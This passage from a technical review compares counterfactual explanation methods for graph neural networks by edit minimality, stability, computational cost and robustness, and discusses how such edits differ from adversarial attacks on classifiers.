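Larger edits were not more relevant. A pair of nodes picked at random from a 25-node graph touches a five-node motif 37% of the time, and a random existing edge does so 25% to 30% of the time, depending on the dataset. RSGG-CE and GIST scored between 0.26 and 0.32, so their edits touched the motif about as often as random deletions would. CF² did better, and on BA-4Motifs 97% of its edits touched the motif, probably because its factual condition makes it look for the whole pattern. DR-CFGNN scored about 0.9 throughout, partly because it can delete edges only from the part of the graph that another explainer has marked as important.

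A high minimality score on the real data does not show that a long explanation is free of irrelevant edits. Suppose an explanation contains k edits that are all needed together, plus any number of irrelevant ones. Only subsets that include all k needed edits change the label. These are about one in 2^k of all subsets, so the score is close to 1 − 1/2^k however many irrelevant edits there are. An explanation with one needed edit among thirty scores about 0.5, and one with three needed edits among 32 scores about 0.88, which is what GIST scored on Twitter with 32 edits. RSGG-CE's 0.99 on BBBP is more convincing, because one irrelevant edit among five would already lower the score to 0.97. Its edit sets there seem to be minimal, but far from the smallest.

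(The scores for nodes are on another scale. Every CF-GNNExplainer explanation on Tree-Cycles is a single deletion, which cannot contain anything unneeded, yet it scores 0.5, while the single edits of the bounded search score 1. The value 0.5 results if one counts both the empty set and the full set as subsets.)

### Whether the same edits come back

A user would expect two nearly identical graphs to get nearly identical edits. The paper on DR-CFGNN tests this by changing about 4% of a graph's edges and node features, usually a single edge or node, without changing the prediction. It then measures the overlap between the old and new edits by dividing the number of shared edits by the number of distinct edits in the two sets.

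RSGG-CE's overlap was between 0.04 and 0.07 on all seven datasets, so its explanations before and after had almost nothing in common. It samples edges at random, so two runs on the same graph would probably differ too. Overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.83 for CF², from 0.29 to 0.96 for GIST, and from 0.79 to 0.95 for DR-CFGNN, and it was at least 0.90 for GCFExplainer. Stability alone does not make a method good, because GCFExplainer proposes the same few graphs for all its inputs, and a method that deleted every edge would also score close to 1. The comparison leaves out the bounded search and the two-phase search, which also picks its edits at random.

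### Comparing across papers

No study compares the two-phase search with the newer generators on the same classifier, and comparing their results across papers is risky, as the BBBP dataset shows. The table gives the validity that four papers report for the same methods on molecules from BBBP.

| Method | Prado-Romero and colleagues (survey) | GIST's own paper | De Sanctis and colleagues | Villia and colleagues |
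|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 85% | – | 25% | 22% |
| CLEAR | 87% | 27% | 23% | – |
| RSGG-CE | – | 40% | 23% | 34% |
| D4Explainer | – | – | 21% | 90% |
| GIST | – | 96% | – | 38% |

D4Explainer is one of the worst methods in one paper and the best generator in another. Each group trained its own classifier and chose its own settings, and the classifier alone can reverse a ranking. In De Sanctis and colleagues' tests on BBBP, six methods, including random editing, scored between 20% and 25%, and 23.5% of the molecules cannot cross the barrier. In the survey, methods that wrecked the molecule scored about 85%. Both results make sense if De Sanctis and colleagues' classifier tends to label a wrecked molecule "crosses" and the survey's tends to label it "does not cross". CF² and CF-GNNExplainer also have identical validity, to two decimal places, on 14 of De Sanctis and colleagues' 18 datasets,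 which is unlikely unless both were deleting nearly everything.

Results for node labels also vary between papers. CF-GNNExplainer changed 63% of the labels on BA-Shapes in InduCE's tests, 64% in ATEX-CF's and 100% in those of Villia and colleagues.

On the autism dataset, Prado-Romero and colleagues reported a validity of 0.603 and 235 edits for RSGG-CE, while the survey reported 1.00 and 9.9 for the two-phase search. Both papers used the same 101 scans, the same platform and ten-fold cross-validation, and their classifiers had similar accuracy, 77% in one and 79% in the other. Two other methods appear in both papers. CF² has a validity of 0.46 and about 655 edits in each, while CLEAR has 0.47 and 1,740 edits in one and 0.55 and 1,479 in the other. These differences are too small to explain the gap between RSGG-CE and the search, which is 40 points in validity and a factor of more than twenty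 in edits. The search is better on these scans, though RSGG-CE had only about 90 graphs to learn from in each fold.

In the same comparison on Tree-Cycles, the generator RSGG-CE makes fewer edits than the search (11 against 57) but has lower validity (0.885 against 0.96). However, the two papers use graphs of different sizes, and the figure of 57 is probably the result of faulty software.

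## What each explanation costs

The searches usually made smaller edits than the generators, so the case for a generator rests largely on price. With amortisation, the cost of each explanation is

cost per explanation = T / N + c

where T is the cost of training, N is the number of explanations the trained model goes on to produce, and c is the cost of handling each new graph. The unit can be queries, seconds or money. Most searches have a T of zero, so a generator breaks even with a search at

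N = T / (c of the search − c of the generator)

Suppose a generator takes an hour to train and then one second per graph, while a search takes ten seconds per graph. The generator makes up its training time after 400 graphs. If it were no faster than the search on each new graph, it would never make up that time.

### Three query counts for one method

Published query counts mix T and c in different ways. For CLEAR on Tree-Cycles, Prado-Romero and colleagues list zero queries per graph in their survey, because the trained model can propose a counterfactual graph without the classifier. They add in the text that training took 270,000 queries, one for each of 450 graphs in each of 600 epochs. In the RSGG-CE paper, three of the same researchers list 4,341.6 queries per graph for CLEAR on a very similar dataset.

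The last figure looks like T / N, the number of training queries divided by the number of test graphs. Dividing 270,000 queries among the 50 graphs of a test fold gives 5,400 each. On the autism scans, training took 91 × 600 = 54,600 queries, or 5,460 for each of ten test scans, which is close to the 5,339.5 in the RSGG-CE paper. If the figure was calculated this way, it depends heavily on the size of the test set. Explaining 5,000 graphs with the same trained model would reduce 4,342 queries per graph to 43.

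The running times in the same table fit this reading. G-CounteRGAN took 632.5 seconds per graph on Tree-Cycles, or 3.7 days for ten folds of 50 graphs each, and the researchers report that a single tuning step for this method took multiple days. RSGG-CE's count of 122 queries, however, seems to exclude training. Filtering the generator's output during 500 epochs over 450 graphs would take 225,000 queries, or 4,500 per test graph. Comparing 122 with 4,342 therefore probably means comparing one method's inference with another's training.

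Other counts need similar care:

- The survey gives MEG zero queries on Tree-Cycles, where its reward did not use the classifier, but training its agent took 272 seconds per graph.
- Dataset lookup has 501 queries per graph on Tree-Cycles and 2,040 on BBBP, one for the input and one for every graph in the dataset. The labels of the dataset do not change from one explanation to the next, so a program that stored them would pay for them once and then need one query per input.
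- XPlore has at most 15 queries per graph. De Sanctis and colleagues count the iterations up to the best counterfactual, but their algorithm has no stopping rule and runs on to a fixed limit, for example 50, in case a closer graph turns up. A user pays for all 50, each with a forward and a backward pass.

### How many explanations repay the training

In the survey, the two-phase search averaged 149 queries per graph on Tree-Cycles. If one of CLEAR's training queries takes as much compute as one search query, CLEAR has to explain about 1,800 graphs (270,000 / 149.45) to make up for its 270,000 training queries, but the dataset has only 500 graphs.

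| Dataset | Graphs in the dataset | CLEAR's training queries | Search queries per graph | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 500 | 270,000 | 149 | about 1,800 explanations |
| Autism scans | 101 | 54,600 | 348 | about 157 |
| BBBP molecules | 2,039 | 9,180 | 315 | about 29 |

The BBBP row is not a useful comparison, even though it favors the generator most, because CLEAR's brief training on that dataset produced unusable edits and the search failed on every molecule.

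The break-even point also doesn't account for validity, which was 53% for CLEAR on Tree-Cycles and 47% on the scans, against 96% and 100% for the search. If a user runs CLEAR first and uses the search wherever CLEAR fails, CLEAR saves search queries only on the graphs where it succeeds, and the break-even point rises to about 3,400 graphs on Tree-Cycles and 330 scans. These figures still assume that an answer with 1,740 edits is a fair substitute for one with ten.

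RSGG-CE also queries the classifier for each new graph. On the scans it used more than twice as many queries as the search, so explaining more scans would never offset the queries used in training. On Tree-Cycles it saved about 28 queries per graph, so if training did take 225,000 queries, it would offset them after about 8,100 graphs.

### Timings on one machine

Comparing running times in seconds avoids some of these problems if the methods run on the same hardware. Villia and colleagues ran all their methods on one workstation with an RTX 4090 graphics card. The table gives their times in seconds for five of the seven graph datasets. For the three generators, the first number is the training time and the second is the time per graph.

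| Dataset | Bounded search | CF² | GCFExplainer | RSGG-CE | GIST | D4Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.6; 0.03 | 89; 0.03 | 2,341; 7.9 |
| BA-4Motifs | 12.7 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.4; 0.005 | 89; 0.02 | 2,151; 8.1 |
| BBBP | 43.4 | 1.6 | 11.4 | 1.3; 0.59 | 209; 0.11 | 19,360; 6.9 |
| Twitter | 59.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 8.8; 0.56 | 10,059; 0.16 | 47,088; 8.6 |
| Graph-SST5 | 46.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 14.5; 0.13 | 24,098; 0.24 | 110,569; 7.1 |

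Villia and colleagues also list a "training time" for CF² and GCFExplainer, which the table omits because it appears to be the total run time. On BBBP, they list 618 seconds for CF² and 4,530 for GCFExplainer. Dividing each figure by the method's time per graph gives 398 graphs for both methods, and the two methods' graph counts also match on every other dataset. The time per graph is therefore a share of the total, and adding the two would count the same work twice.

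GCFExplainer is a search method, but that total can be spread across inputs, like the compute used to train a generative model. Its random walk has a preset length (61,500 steps on BBBP), so the share per graph falls as the number of inputs grows.

D4Explainer takes far longer than any other method. Training on Graph-SST5 took almost 31 hours. (Its training times on two of the synthetic datasets agree to the thousandth of a second, so the researchers probably extrapolated them from shorter runs.) After training, it needs about seven or eight seconds per graph. CF² needs no training and takes less time per graph, so it is faster however many graphs are explained. But D4Explainer solved 90% of the BBBP molecules, while CF² solved only 22%.

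D4Explainer compares better with the bounded search on the real data, where the search is slow and misses many graphs. Its total time, including training, falls below the search's after about 530 molecules on BBBP, 930 sentences on Twitter and 2,800 on Graph-SST5. Each of these numbers is larger than the dataset's test set. Training and inference together take about 101 seconds per molecule for the 205 test molecules of BBBP, and would take 8.8 seconds per molecule for 10,000.

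RSGG-CE, at the other extreme, takes less time than the bounded search from the first molecule onward. However, its training times are hard to believe. Thirty epochs over 1,631 molecules in batches of four make about 12,000 updates, and 1.3 seconds would leave a tenth of a millisecond for each. Perhaps an "epoch" in this software covers only a few batches, which would explain the short training times and might help explain why the method solved only 34% of the molecules.

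On Graph-SST5, GIST takes 6.7 hours to train. Counting that training, it takes less total time than the bounded search once it has explained about 520 sentences, but less than CF² only after about 20,000.

For node labels, the search method, CF-GNNExplainer, was faster throughout, taking 1.0 to 2.5 seconds per node. On BA-Shapes, the generative method, D4Explainer, trained for 32 minutes, then took 13.5 seconds per node and changed the predicted label for about half as many nodes as CF-GNNExplainer.

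None of these figures includes tuning time. Trying ten settings of D4Explainer on Graph-SST5 would take nearly 13 days. Search methods also have settings to tune, but a user can test each one on a few graphs without training anything first. De Sanctis and colleagues, for example, choose XPlore's edit penalty and step size by trying several values.

### Queries that cost little, and queries that cost a lot

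The number of queries is a good measure of running time only when queries take up most of that time. The weighted and unweighted versions of the two-phase search used almost the same number of queries per autism scan, 362 and 348, but the survey lists 83 seconds for the weighted version and 3.2 seconds for the unweighted one. The extra time must go into the weighting.

*From Explanations to Interventions* (2026) gives a cleaner measurement on dynamic graphs. Its method uses a trace of the model's computation to choose which edits to test. On four datasets it needed 75% to 80% fewer runs of the model than a greedy search that treats the model as a black box, but across the six datasets in the timing test it was only 1.3 to 3.2 times as fast. On the Wikipedia data, 76% fewer runs cut the average time from 1.25 seconds to 0.59. The method solved 93% of the cases that the greedy search solved.

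When the classifier is very cheap, a search is hard to beat. With the cycle-checking program on Tree-Cycles, the two-phase search took 0.07 seconds per graph for 149 queries. CLEAR took 2.47 seconds with none. On those figures CLEAR loses on every graph, before one counts its training. (That is far slower than Ma and colleagues' own timing, so the survey's figure may include set-up work.)

The number of queries matters more when the classifier is a remote service that charges for each call. At one cent per query, the same search would cost about $1.50 per graph, and 270,000 training queries would cost $2,700. CLEAR could not train on such a service because it needs gradients, but RSGG-CE could.

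Generators gain most from batching, which means running many graphs through the classifier at once. A graphics card can often process dozens of small graphs in little more time than one. In the RSGG-CE paper, the tuned setting for CLEAR puts 15% of the training graphs in each batch. At that size, 270,000 queries on Tree-Cycles become about 4,200 batches. If a batch took as long as a single query, CLEAR would break even with the two-phase search after about 28 graphs instead of 1,800.

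The two-phase search cannot batch its queries for one graph, because each prediction determines the next edit. But it can search many graphs in parallel, with one query per graph in each batch, which brings the break-even point most of the way back to its earlier value. An exhaustive search can batch its queries even for a single graph. For example, all 300 single-edge edits of a 25-node molecule fit in one batch.

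Graph size affects some methods more than others. The 116-region scans have 13 times as many node pairs as the 32-node synthetic graphs (6,670 versus 496). The two-phase search needed 2.3 times as many queries on the scans, while MEG, which has one possible action for each pair, produced nothing on them within two days.

De Sanctis and colleagues report that XPlore's running time per iteration is linear in the number of edges, rising to quadratic in the number of nodes on dense graphs. That estimate seems too low for sparse graphs, because updating XPlore's table of node pairs takes quadratic time in the number of nodes on any graph. The difference hardly matters with 25 nodes, but it would on a large citation network.

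### Deadlines and long queues

For a user waiting for an answer, the time each explanation takes matters more than the total computation. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes an anti-money-laundering system that must fetch the data, score a payment and decide on it within 200 milliseconds. Searching for an explanation takes far longer, so the system searches offline and trains a network to predict the result in a single pass. Its designers prefer to give investigators counterfactual statements, such as which two payments would bring the score below the threshold if removed, because investigators can check them against the account.

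Few of the graph methods would meet that limit. In Villia and colleagues' timings, GIST took under 200 milliseconds per graph on six of the seven datasets and 240 on the seventh. RSGG-CE took more than half a second on BBBP and Twitter, and D4Explainer far exceeded the limit on every dataset. The two-phase search took 70 milliseconds on Tree-Cycles but more than three seconds on a brain scan.

A trained explainer is also the better choice when there are many cases to explain. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) compares a trained explainer with fresh optimisation for each case, using detectors that flag suspicious edges in changing graphs. Its explanations score parts of the input instead of listing edits, but the same trade-off in computing time applies. The trained explainer took 0.66 milliseconds per explanation, while fresh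 optimisation took 178 milliseconds per edge. For 10,000 alarms, that is about seven seconds against half an hour. Fresh optimisation gave somewhat more faithful explanations, so the paper recommends it when an analyst has a few cases to settle and enough time, and the trained explainer when there are many alarms.

A search can also meet a deadline by stopping early. DR-CFGNN, the hybrid in *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, samples and queries until it reaches a set number of iterations or a time limit. The user then fixes c in advance, but a lower limit lowers validity, as it did when the bounded search ran out of time on some graphs. InduCE's speed-up over mask searches counts only inference time, as do most speed-ups reported in this field. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026),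 which is not about graphs, sets a better example by reporting training time, inference time and their total, alongside baselines whose running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs.

### When the classifier changes

In the formula, N counts only the explanations produced between classifier updates, because the generator goes out of date when the classifier is replaced. That number can be much smaller than the total a hospital or laboratory will ever need. If a hospital retrains CLEAR for each version of its classifier and explains 100 scans per version, training alone takes 546 queries per scan, whereas the two-phase search takes 348.

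Continuing training from the old weights for 150 epochs, instead of starting again and training for 600, would reduce the number of queries to about 137 per scan, although nobody has tested whether such a short update would be enough for CLEAR.

Bechtoldt and Bender normally train GDCE-I's diffusion model on the classifier's predictions, but the method also accepts the recorded labels. A model trained on recorded labels does not depend on any classifier, so it could stay in use after the classifier is updated, with the new classifier checking each proposal, but the risk of edits that have nothing to do with the classifier is higher.

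Search methods need no retraining when the classifier is updated, but their results can still change. Bechtoldt and Bender ran several methods on the same Mutagenicity molecules, changing only the classifier. They tested each method with the classifier from its own paper and with a shared one. C2Explainer, a gradient search, changed 98% of the labels with its own classifier and 69% with the shared one, while its edits grew from about 8% of the molecule's edge count to 139%. The share of labels changed fell from 82% to 62% for CF² and rose from 91% to 97% for GDCE-I. A user who picks a method by its results with one classifier may have to choose again when the classifier changes.

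## Whether the edits explain the classifier or only fool it

An edit that changes the label under one classifier may not change it under another trained on the same molecules. Such an edit resembles an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Counterfactual methods work in almost the same way, altering the input graph as little as possible until the label changes. A search for the fewest edits will exploit any weak point in the classifier's weights, so the edit it returns may have little to do with how the classifier labels ordinary graphs.

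Bechtoldt and Bender argue that a trustworthy counterfactual graph should resemble real graphs, and that most realistic graphs close to it should also get the new label. The smallest edit that changes the prediction stops just past the decision boundary, possibly in a small pocket where graphs get a different label from those around them. Generative methods are designed to produce plausible graphs instead, but Bechtoldt and Bender, who built a generator themselves, point out that plausibility is not enough because such pockets also occur among realistic graphs.

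### Telling an explanation from an attack

Lucic and colleagues distinguish adversarial attacks from counterfactual explanations by intent, since attacks are meant to fool the model and counterfactuals to explain it. But the same deleted edge could serve either purpose, so intent can't be determined from the edited graph. *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence* (Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites a more definite criterion from Timo Freiesleben, that an adversarial example, unlike a counterfactual, must be misclassified.

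In the triangle with a tail, removing edge 1-3 leaves a tree. If the label becomes "no cycle", the classifier is right, and the edit is a genuine counterfactual. If removing the tail edge 4-5 also produces "no cycle", the classifier is wrong because the triangle is still there, and the edit is adversarial. Applying this criterion requires the true label of the edited graph. The label is easy to determine for cycles, but for a molecule that nobody has made, it may require laboratory work.

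Validity and edit size don't depend on the true label, so an attack can score well on both. Mohammadi and colleagues compared CF² with Nettack, an attack that changes the predicted label of a single node, on the synthetic BA-Shapes graph. For a fair comparison, they let Nettack delete only edges within three steps of the target. When only a few deletions were allowed, Nettack changed more predictions than CF². Nettack was not designed to explain predictions, so high validity with few edits is weak evidence that a method explains the classifier.

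On Mutagenicity, where the classifier predicts graph labels, GCFExplainer covered more molecules than Meta Attack and made smaller changes. This comparison was less even, because GCFExplainer maximises the coverage that the test measured, while Meta Attack is designed to damage a classifier as a whole.

Zhang and colleagues use the similarity between attacks and counterfactual explanations in their method ATEX-CF, which takes its candidate edge additions from an attack. They hypothesise that the edges an attack adds closely resemble the counterfactual explanation of the unattacked graph. If that explanation consists of deletions, the two sets cannot share an edge, because the attack adds only edges that the graph lacks. Any resemblance must then lie in shared nodes, similar structure or nearby embeddings, which is a looser connection than the hypothesis suggests.

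As evidence that CF-GNNExplainer's edits are not adversarial, Lucic and colleagues also report that at least 94% of them fell inside the planted shapes. Later measurements are inconsistent. In *GNNX-Bench*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) found 100% on Tree-Cycles and 92% on BA-Shapes. Villia and colleagues (2026) found 59% and 64%, even though they counted any edit that touched the shape. CF² on Tree-Cycles instead scored lower in *GNNX-Bench* (75%) than in the 2026 study (98%). Kosan and colleagues had switched off CF²'s factual condition, which may explain its lower score there, but not why CF-GNNExplainer did so much worse in 2026.

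Even a perfect score can mislead, because the measure is valid only if the classifier uses the planted shape. If the classifier has learned some other cue, an edit outside the shape is the correct explanation but is scored as a mistake.

### What an odd edit reveals

If deleting a bond in a side chain changes a classifier's prediction from "mutagenic" to "harmless", that is a fact about the classifier, even if it seems absurd to a chemist. A laboratory needs to know it when deciding whether to trust the classifier. Zhang and colleagues describe a classifier that wrongly assigns a paper to theoretical mathematics until someone adds a citation link to a prize-winning AI paper. Even if the link is unrealistic, it shows that the classifier depends too heavily on a few well-known nodes.

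*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) makes the content of such an explanation precise. If the closest graph with another label is m edits away, then every graph fewer than m edits away keeps the original label. For a 25-node graph and m = 3, this rule covers the 45,150 graphs that differ from the input by one or two edges, and anyone can check it by querying the classifier.

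The rule holds only if no smaller edit changes the prediction, and it covers fewer graphs as the edit gets smaller. At m = 1, it covers only the input itself, so the edit shows only that one neighbouring graph gets a different prediction. One-edit answers, which rank best in most comparisons, therefore tell a user the least about how the classifier behaves around the input.

Generators raise a different problem. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), which is about counterfactual explanations in general, argues that if a separate model trained on the data determines what is realistic, the explanations may seem plausible to people without describing the classifier. Suppose a classifier labels every molecule with a detached atom harmless. A search that deletes bonds would soon find this fault. A generator trained on whole molecules would hardly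 ever detach an atom, so its explanations would not reveal the fault.

The 2023 paper proposes deriving plausibility from the classifier instead. It uses the classifier's own scores to estimate how typical an input is, through energy-based modelling, and how certain its label is, through conformal prediction. The classifier therefore limits how plausible the counterfactuals can be. The method needs gradients but no generator.

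Which kind of answer is better depends partly on who asks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who could win approval through a link to a billionaire. They reject that edit as implausible and prefer a link to an ordinary peer. That choice makes sense for the applicant, but an auditor at the bank would find the billionaire link more useful.

### A second classifier as a check

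In August 2026, Bechtoldt and Bender published a comparison that tests directly for adversarial edits. They count a label change as confirmed only if it also occurs in a second classifier trained separately to imitate the first.

Bechtoldt and Bender test their own method, GDCE-I, which replays recorded diffusion noise under a new label. Their comparison covers four datasets and uses one classifier per dataset for all methods. They use five samples of 100 test graphs, or all 174 test graphs for PROTEINS. Before scoring, they round any fractional edges or atom types and query the classifier again. UCExplainer, a 2026 mask method by Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei, can change atom and bond types.

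Each cell gives the percentage of graphs whose label changed, then the percentage that the second classifier confirmed. For the two molecule datasets, a third figure gives the percentage that were confirmed and also passed a chemistry program's check of valence and bonding.

| Method | Mutagenicity | Benzene | PROTEINS | TWITTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 62, 51, 51 | 57, 55, 0 | 76, 73 | 19, 13 |
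| C2Explainer | 69, 56, 0.2 | 67, 61, 9 | 43, 37 | 5, 4 |
| XPlore | 92, 59, 5 | 67, 60, 21 | 80, 65 | 14, 8 |
| UCExplainer | 16, 15, 9 | 20, 18, 9 | 24, 22 | 53, 47 |
| D4Explainer | 14, 13, 12 | 29, 29, 29 | 13, 12 | 0, 0 |
| GDCE-I | 97, 89, 74 | 89, 86, 36 | 85, 75 | 100, 95 |

The generator, GDCE-I, does best on Mutagenicity. XPlore, a gradient-guided search, changed 92% of the labels, but more than a third of those changes failed with the second classifier, and only 5% of its molecules passed every test. For GDCE-I, 9% of the changes failed with the second classifier, and 74% of the molecules passed every test. XPlore doesn't specify bond types for the edges it adds, so Bechtoldt and Bender treated each one as a single bond. Single bonds are the least likely to break valence, so this choice doesn't explain XPlore's low score.

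The other datasets are less clear-cut. CF² scores zero for chemistry on Benzene, where it can remove a benzene ring only by deleting edges. The remaining bonds keep their original types, so a broken ring still contains bonds marked as aromatic, which the program rejects. A chemist could easily relabel them, so the zero probably reflects how the bonds are labelled as much as the edit itself. On PROTEINS, GDCE-I had 130 confirmed changes out of 174 and CF² had 127, a negligible difference, but CF² altered nearly half of the edges. On TWITTER, the two methods that can replace words did far better than the four for which the comparison lists only edge changes. That result depends more on which edits a method may make than on whether it searches or generates.

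Agreement with a second classifier is also a weaker test than it seems. C2Explainer made more edits than the molecules have bonds, and almost none of its outputs were valid, yet 81% of its prediction changes transferred to the second classifier. Two networks trained on intact molecules may well give the same label to any badly damaged one. For GDCE-I, some agreement is expected by design, because its diffusion model and the second classifier both learn from the first classifier's predictions. An edit that fails to transfer still changes the prediction of the classifier the user asked about, and it may reveal the fault an auditor is looking for.

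### Molecules in pieces

A valence check accepts some graphs that are not meaningful molecules. For example, cutting one bond in a chain leaves two fragments, and both may pass the check. *GNNX-Bench* tested for this by counting how many counterfactual graphs were still connected. Its results cover two explainers, CF² and RCExplainer, which only delete edges.

On Mutagenicity, Kosan and colleagues used how often the original molecules are connected to estimate how many counterfactual graphs should be. For CF², they expected about 207 connected graphs and found none. For RCExplainer, they expected 233 and found 70. The shortfall was also statistically significant on the AIDS molecules, but not on the much smaller MUTAG dataset.

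In Bechtoldt and Bender's comparison, nearly all of CF²'s confirmed changes on Mutagenicity passed the chemistry check. The classifiers and settings differ, but the two results suggest that many of those "valid" outputs were collections of fragments. Fragments from any other method, including GDCE-I, would also pass this check.

Kosan and colleagues blame the goal of finding the smallest edit, which ignores whether anyone could carry it out. They suggest adding to the objective a generative model's estimate of how likely a graph is. But CLEAR, the only generator in their wider benchmark, performed poorly. It needed 165 edits on the AIDS molecules, which average 16 atoms, and ran out of memory on three of the six graph datasets.

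### Small disturbances

If an explanation reflects something general about the classifier, a trivial change to the input should not overturn it. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) builds on this idea with a method called RCExplainer. The method finds the classifier's decision boundaries, which many graphs with the same predicted label share, and trains a neural network to choose which edges to delete based on those boundaries. Because the boundaries are shared, the paper argues, the explanations do not overfit noise. The method works only for piecewise linear networks, such as those built from ReLU units.

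In *GNNX-Bench*, RCExplainer was the most stable counterfactual method overall when Kosan and colleagues added random noise to the edges or retrained the explainer with another random seed. But its validity was low. It deleted about one edge per graph and changed the predicted label for 60% of graphs on Mutagenicity, 9% on AIDS and 4% on PROTEINS.

The stability scores are too high for methods that make small edits. Kosan and colleagues compared whole counterfactual graphs, dividing the number of shared edges by the number of distinct edges in the two graphs. A Mutagenicity molecule has about 31 bonds. If one run deletes one bond and the next run deletes a different one, the results still share 29 of 31 bonds and score 0.94, although the explanations have nothing in common. RCExplainer scored 0.96 to 0.98 between seeds, so it may well have chosen a different bond for many molecules. CLEAR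 was clearly unstable on AIDS, where it scored 0.19 to 0.20 and its outputs hardly resembled one another. Comparing only the edits, as the paper on DR-CFGNN does, avoids the problem.

### Changing the classifier

An explanation should change when the classifier does, because one that stayed the same for every network would describe the data, not the classifier. D4Explainer's reliance on the specific network architecture, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation, is therefore not a flaw in itself. The problem is that the measured quality of the methods also changes with the classifier.

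When Bechtoldt and Bender switched to a shared classifier on Mutagenicity, C2Explainer's validity fell by 30 points and D4Explainer's fell by roughly half, from 0.296. The methods that had scored best on their own classifiers lost the most, as one would expect if their developers had tuned them on those classifiers.

Bechtoldt and Bender stress that GDCE-I's results changed by at most six points in the same test. But when they ran it on a classifier that takes bond types as input, its validity on Mutagenicity fell from 97% to 77%. The share confirmed by the second classifier fell from 89% to 63%, and the share that also passed the chemistry check fell from 74% to 53%. The two classifiers are about equally accurate, at 81%. On Benzene, GDCE-I's validity was higher with the bond-aware classifier, at 95% instead of 89%.

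The older benchmark contains a more extreme case on the AIDS molecules, where RCExplainer changed 9% of the labels from a graph convolutional network, 7% from a graph isomorphism network (GIN), and 90% from a graph attention network. It deleted a single edge each time, and all three classifiers were at least 98% accurate. A user who saw only the attention network's result would rate RCExplainer highly, but that result may be due more to how easily deleting one edge changes that network's predictions.

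Mohammadi and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they tried to reproduce published results. CF²'s validity varied between 0.58 and 0.90, depending on how well the classifier performed and how the data were prepared.

Randomness in the explainer accounts for only part of this. Kosan and colleagues also used CF² to produce factual explanations, picking the ten most important edges of each Mutagenicity molecule. Two runs on the same classifier shared nearly nine of the ten edges, while runs on classifiers with different architectures shared six or seven.

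### How one method scored 82% and 0% on Twitter

Villia and colleagues (2026) found that D4Explainer changed 82% of the labels on "Twitter", while Bechtoldt and Bender (2026) found that it changed none on "TWITTER", which is a different dataset.

| | Villia and colleagues | Bechtoldt and Bender |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 6,940 | 65,031 |
| Sentiment labels | 3 | 2 |
| Description of each word | 768 numbers | One of 238 words |
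| Test graphs | 692 | 500, in five samples |
| Treatment of fractional edges | No rule stated | Rounded at 0.5, label checked again |
| Labels changed | 82% | 0% |

Each group also made its own splits and trained its own classifier. Bechtoldt and Bender's classifier is right on only 65% of test tweets. Villia and colleagues count a graph as solved if any of several candidates changes the label, and with three labels, a change to either of the other two counts. They also gave the counterfactual term in D4Explainer's loss a weight of 0.5, whereas Chen and colleagues used at most 0.1, and a higher weight pushes the network harder to change the label.

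Bechtoldt and Bender found that D4Explainer checks labels on fractional edges, so rounding alone could turn a high score into zero. Suppose a sentence has 21 words and 20 edges, which leaves 190 absent pairs, and the network gives each absent pair a probability of 4%. Together these fractional edges weigh as much as nearly eight whole ones, which may be enough to change the label. Sampling whole edges from these probabilities would also add about eight, close to the 8.2 edits that Villia and colleagues report. Rounding at 0.5 adds none of the 190 pairs, and if the network has kept the existing edges above 0.5, the output is the unchanged input.

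The figures of 4% and eight edges are illustrative, and neither study isolates the effect of rounding from the other differences. The dataset may not be the whole explanation, because D4Explainer's validity also varied widely between studies that used the same BBBP molecules. Scoring one trained D4Explainer before and after rounding, on the same graphs and with the same classifier, would show how much of the 82% depends on edges that no real sentence graph contains.
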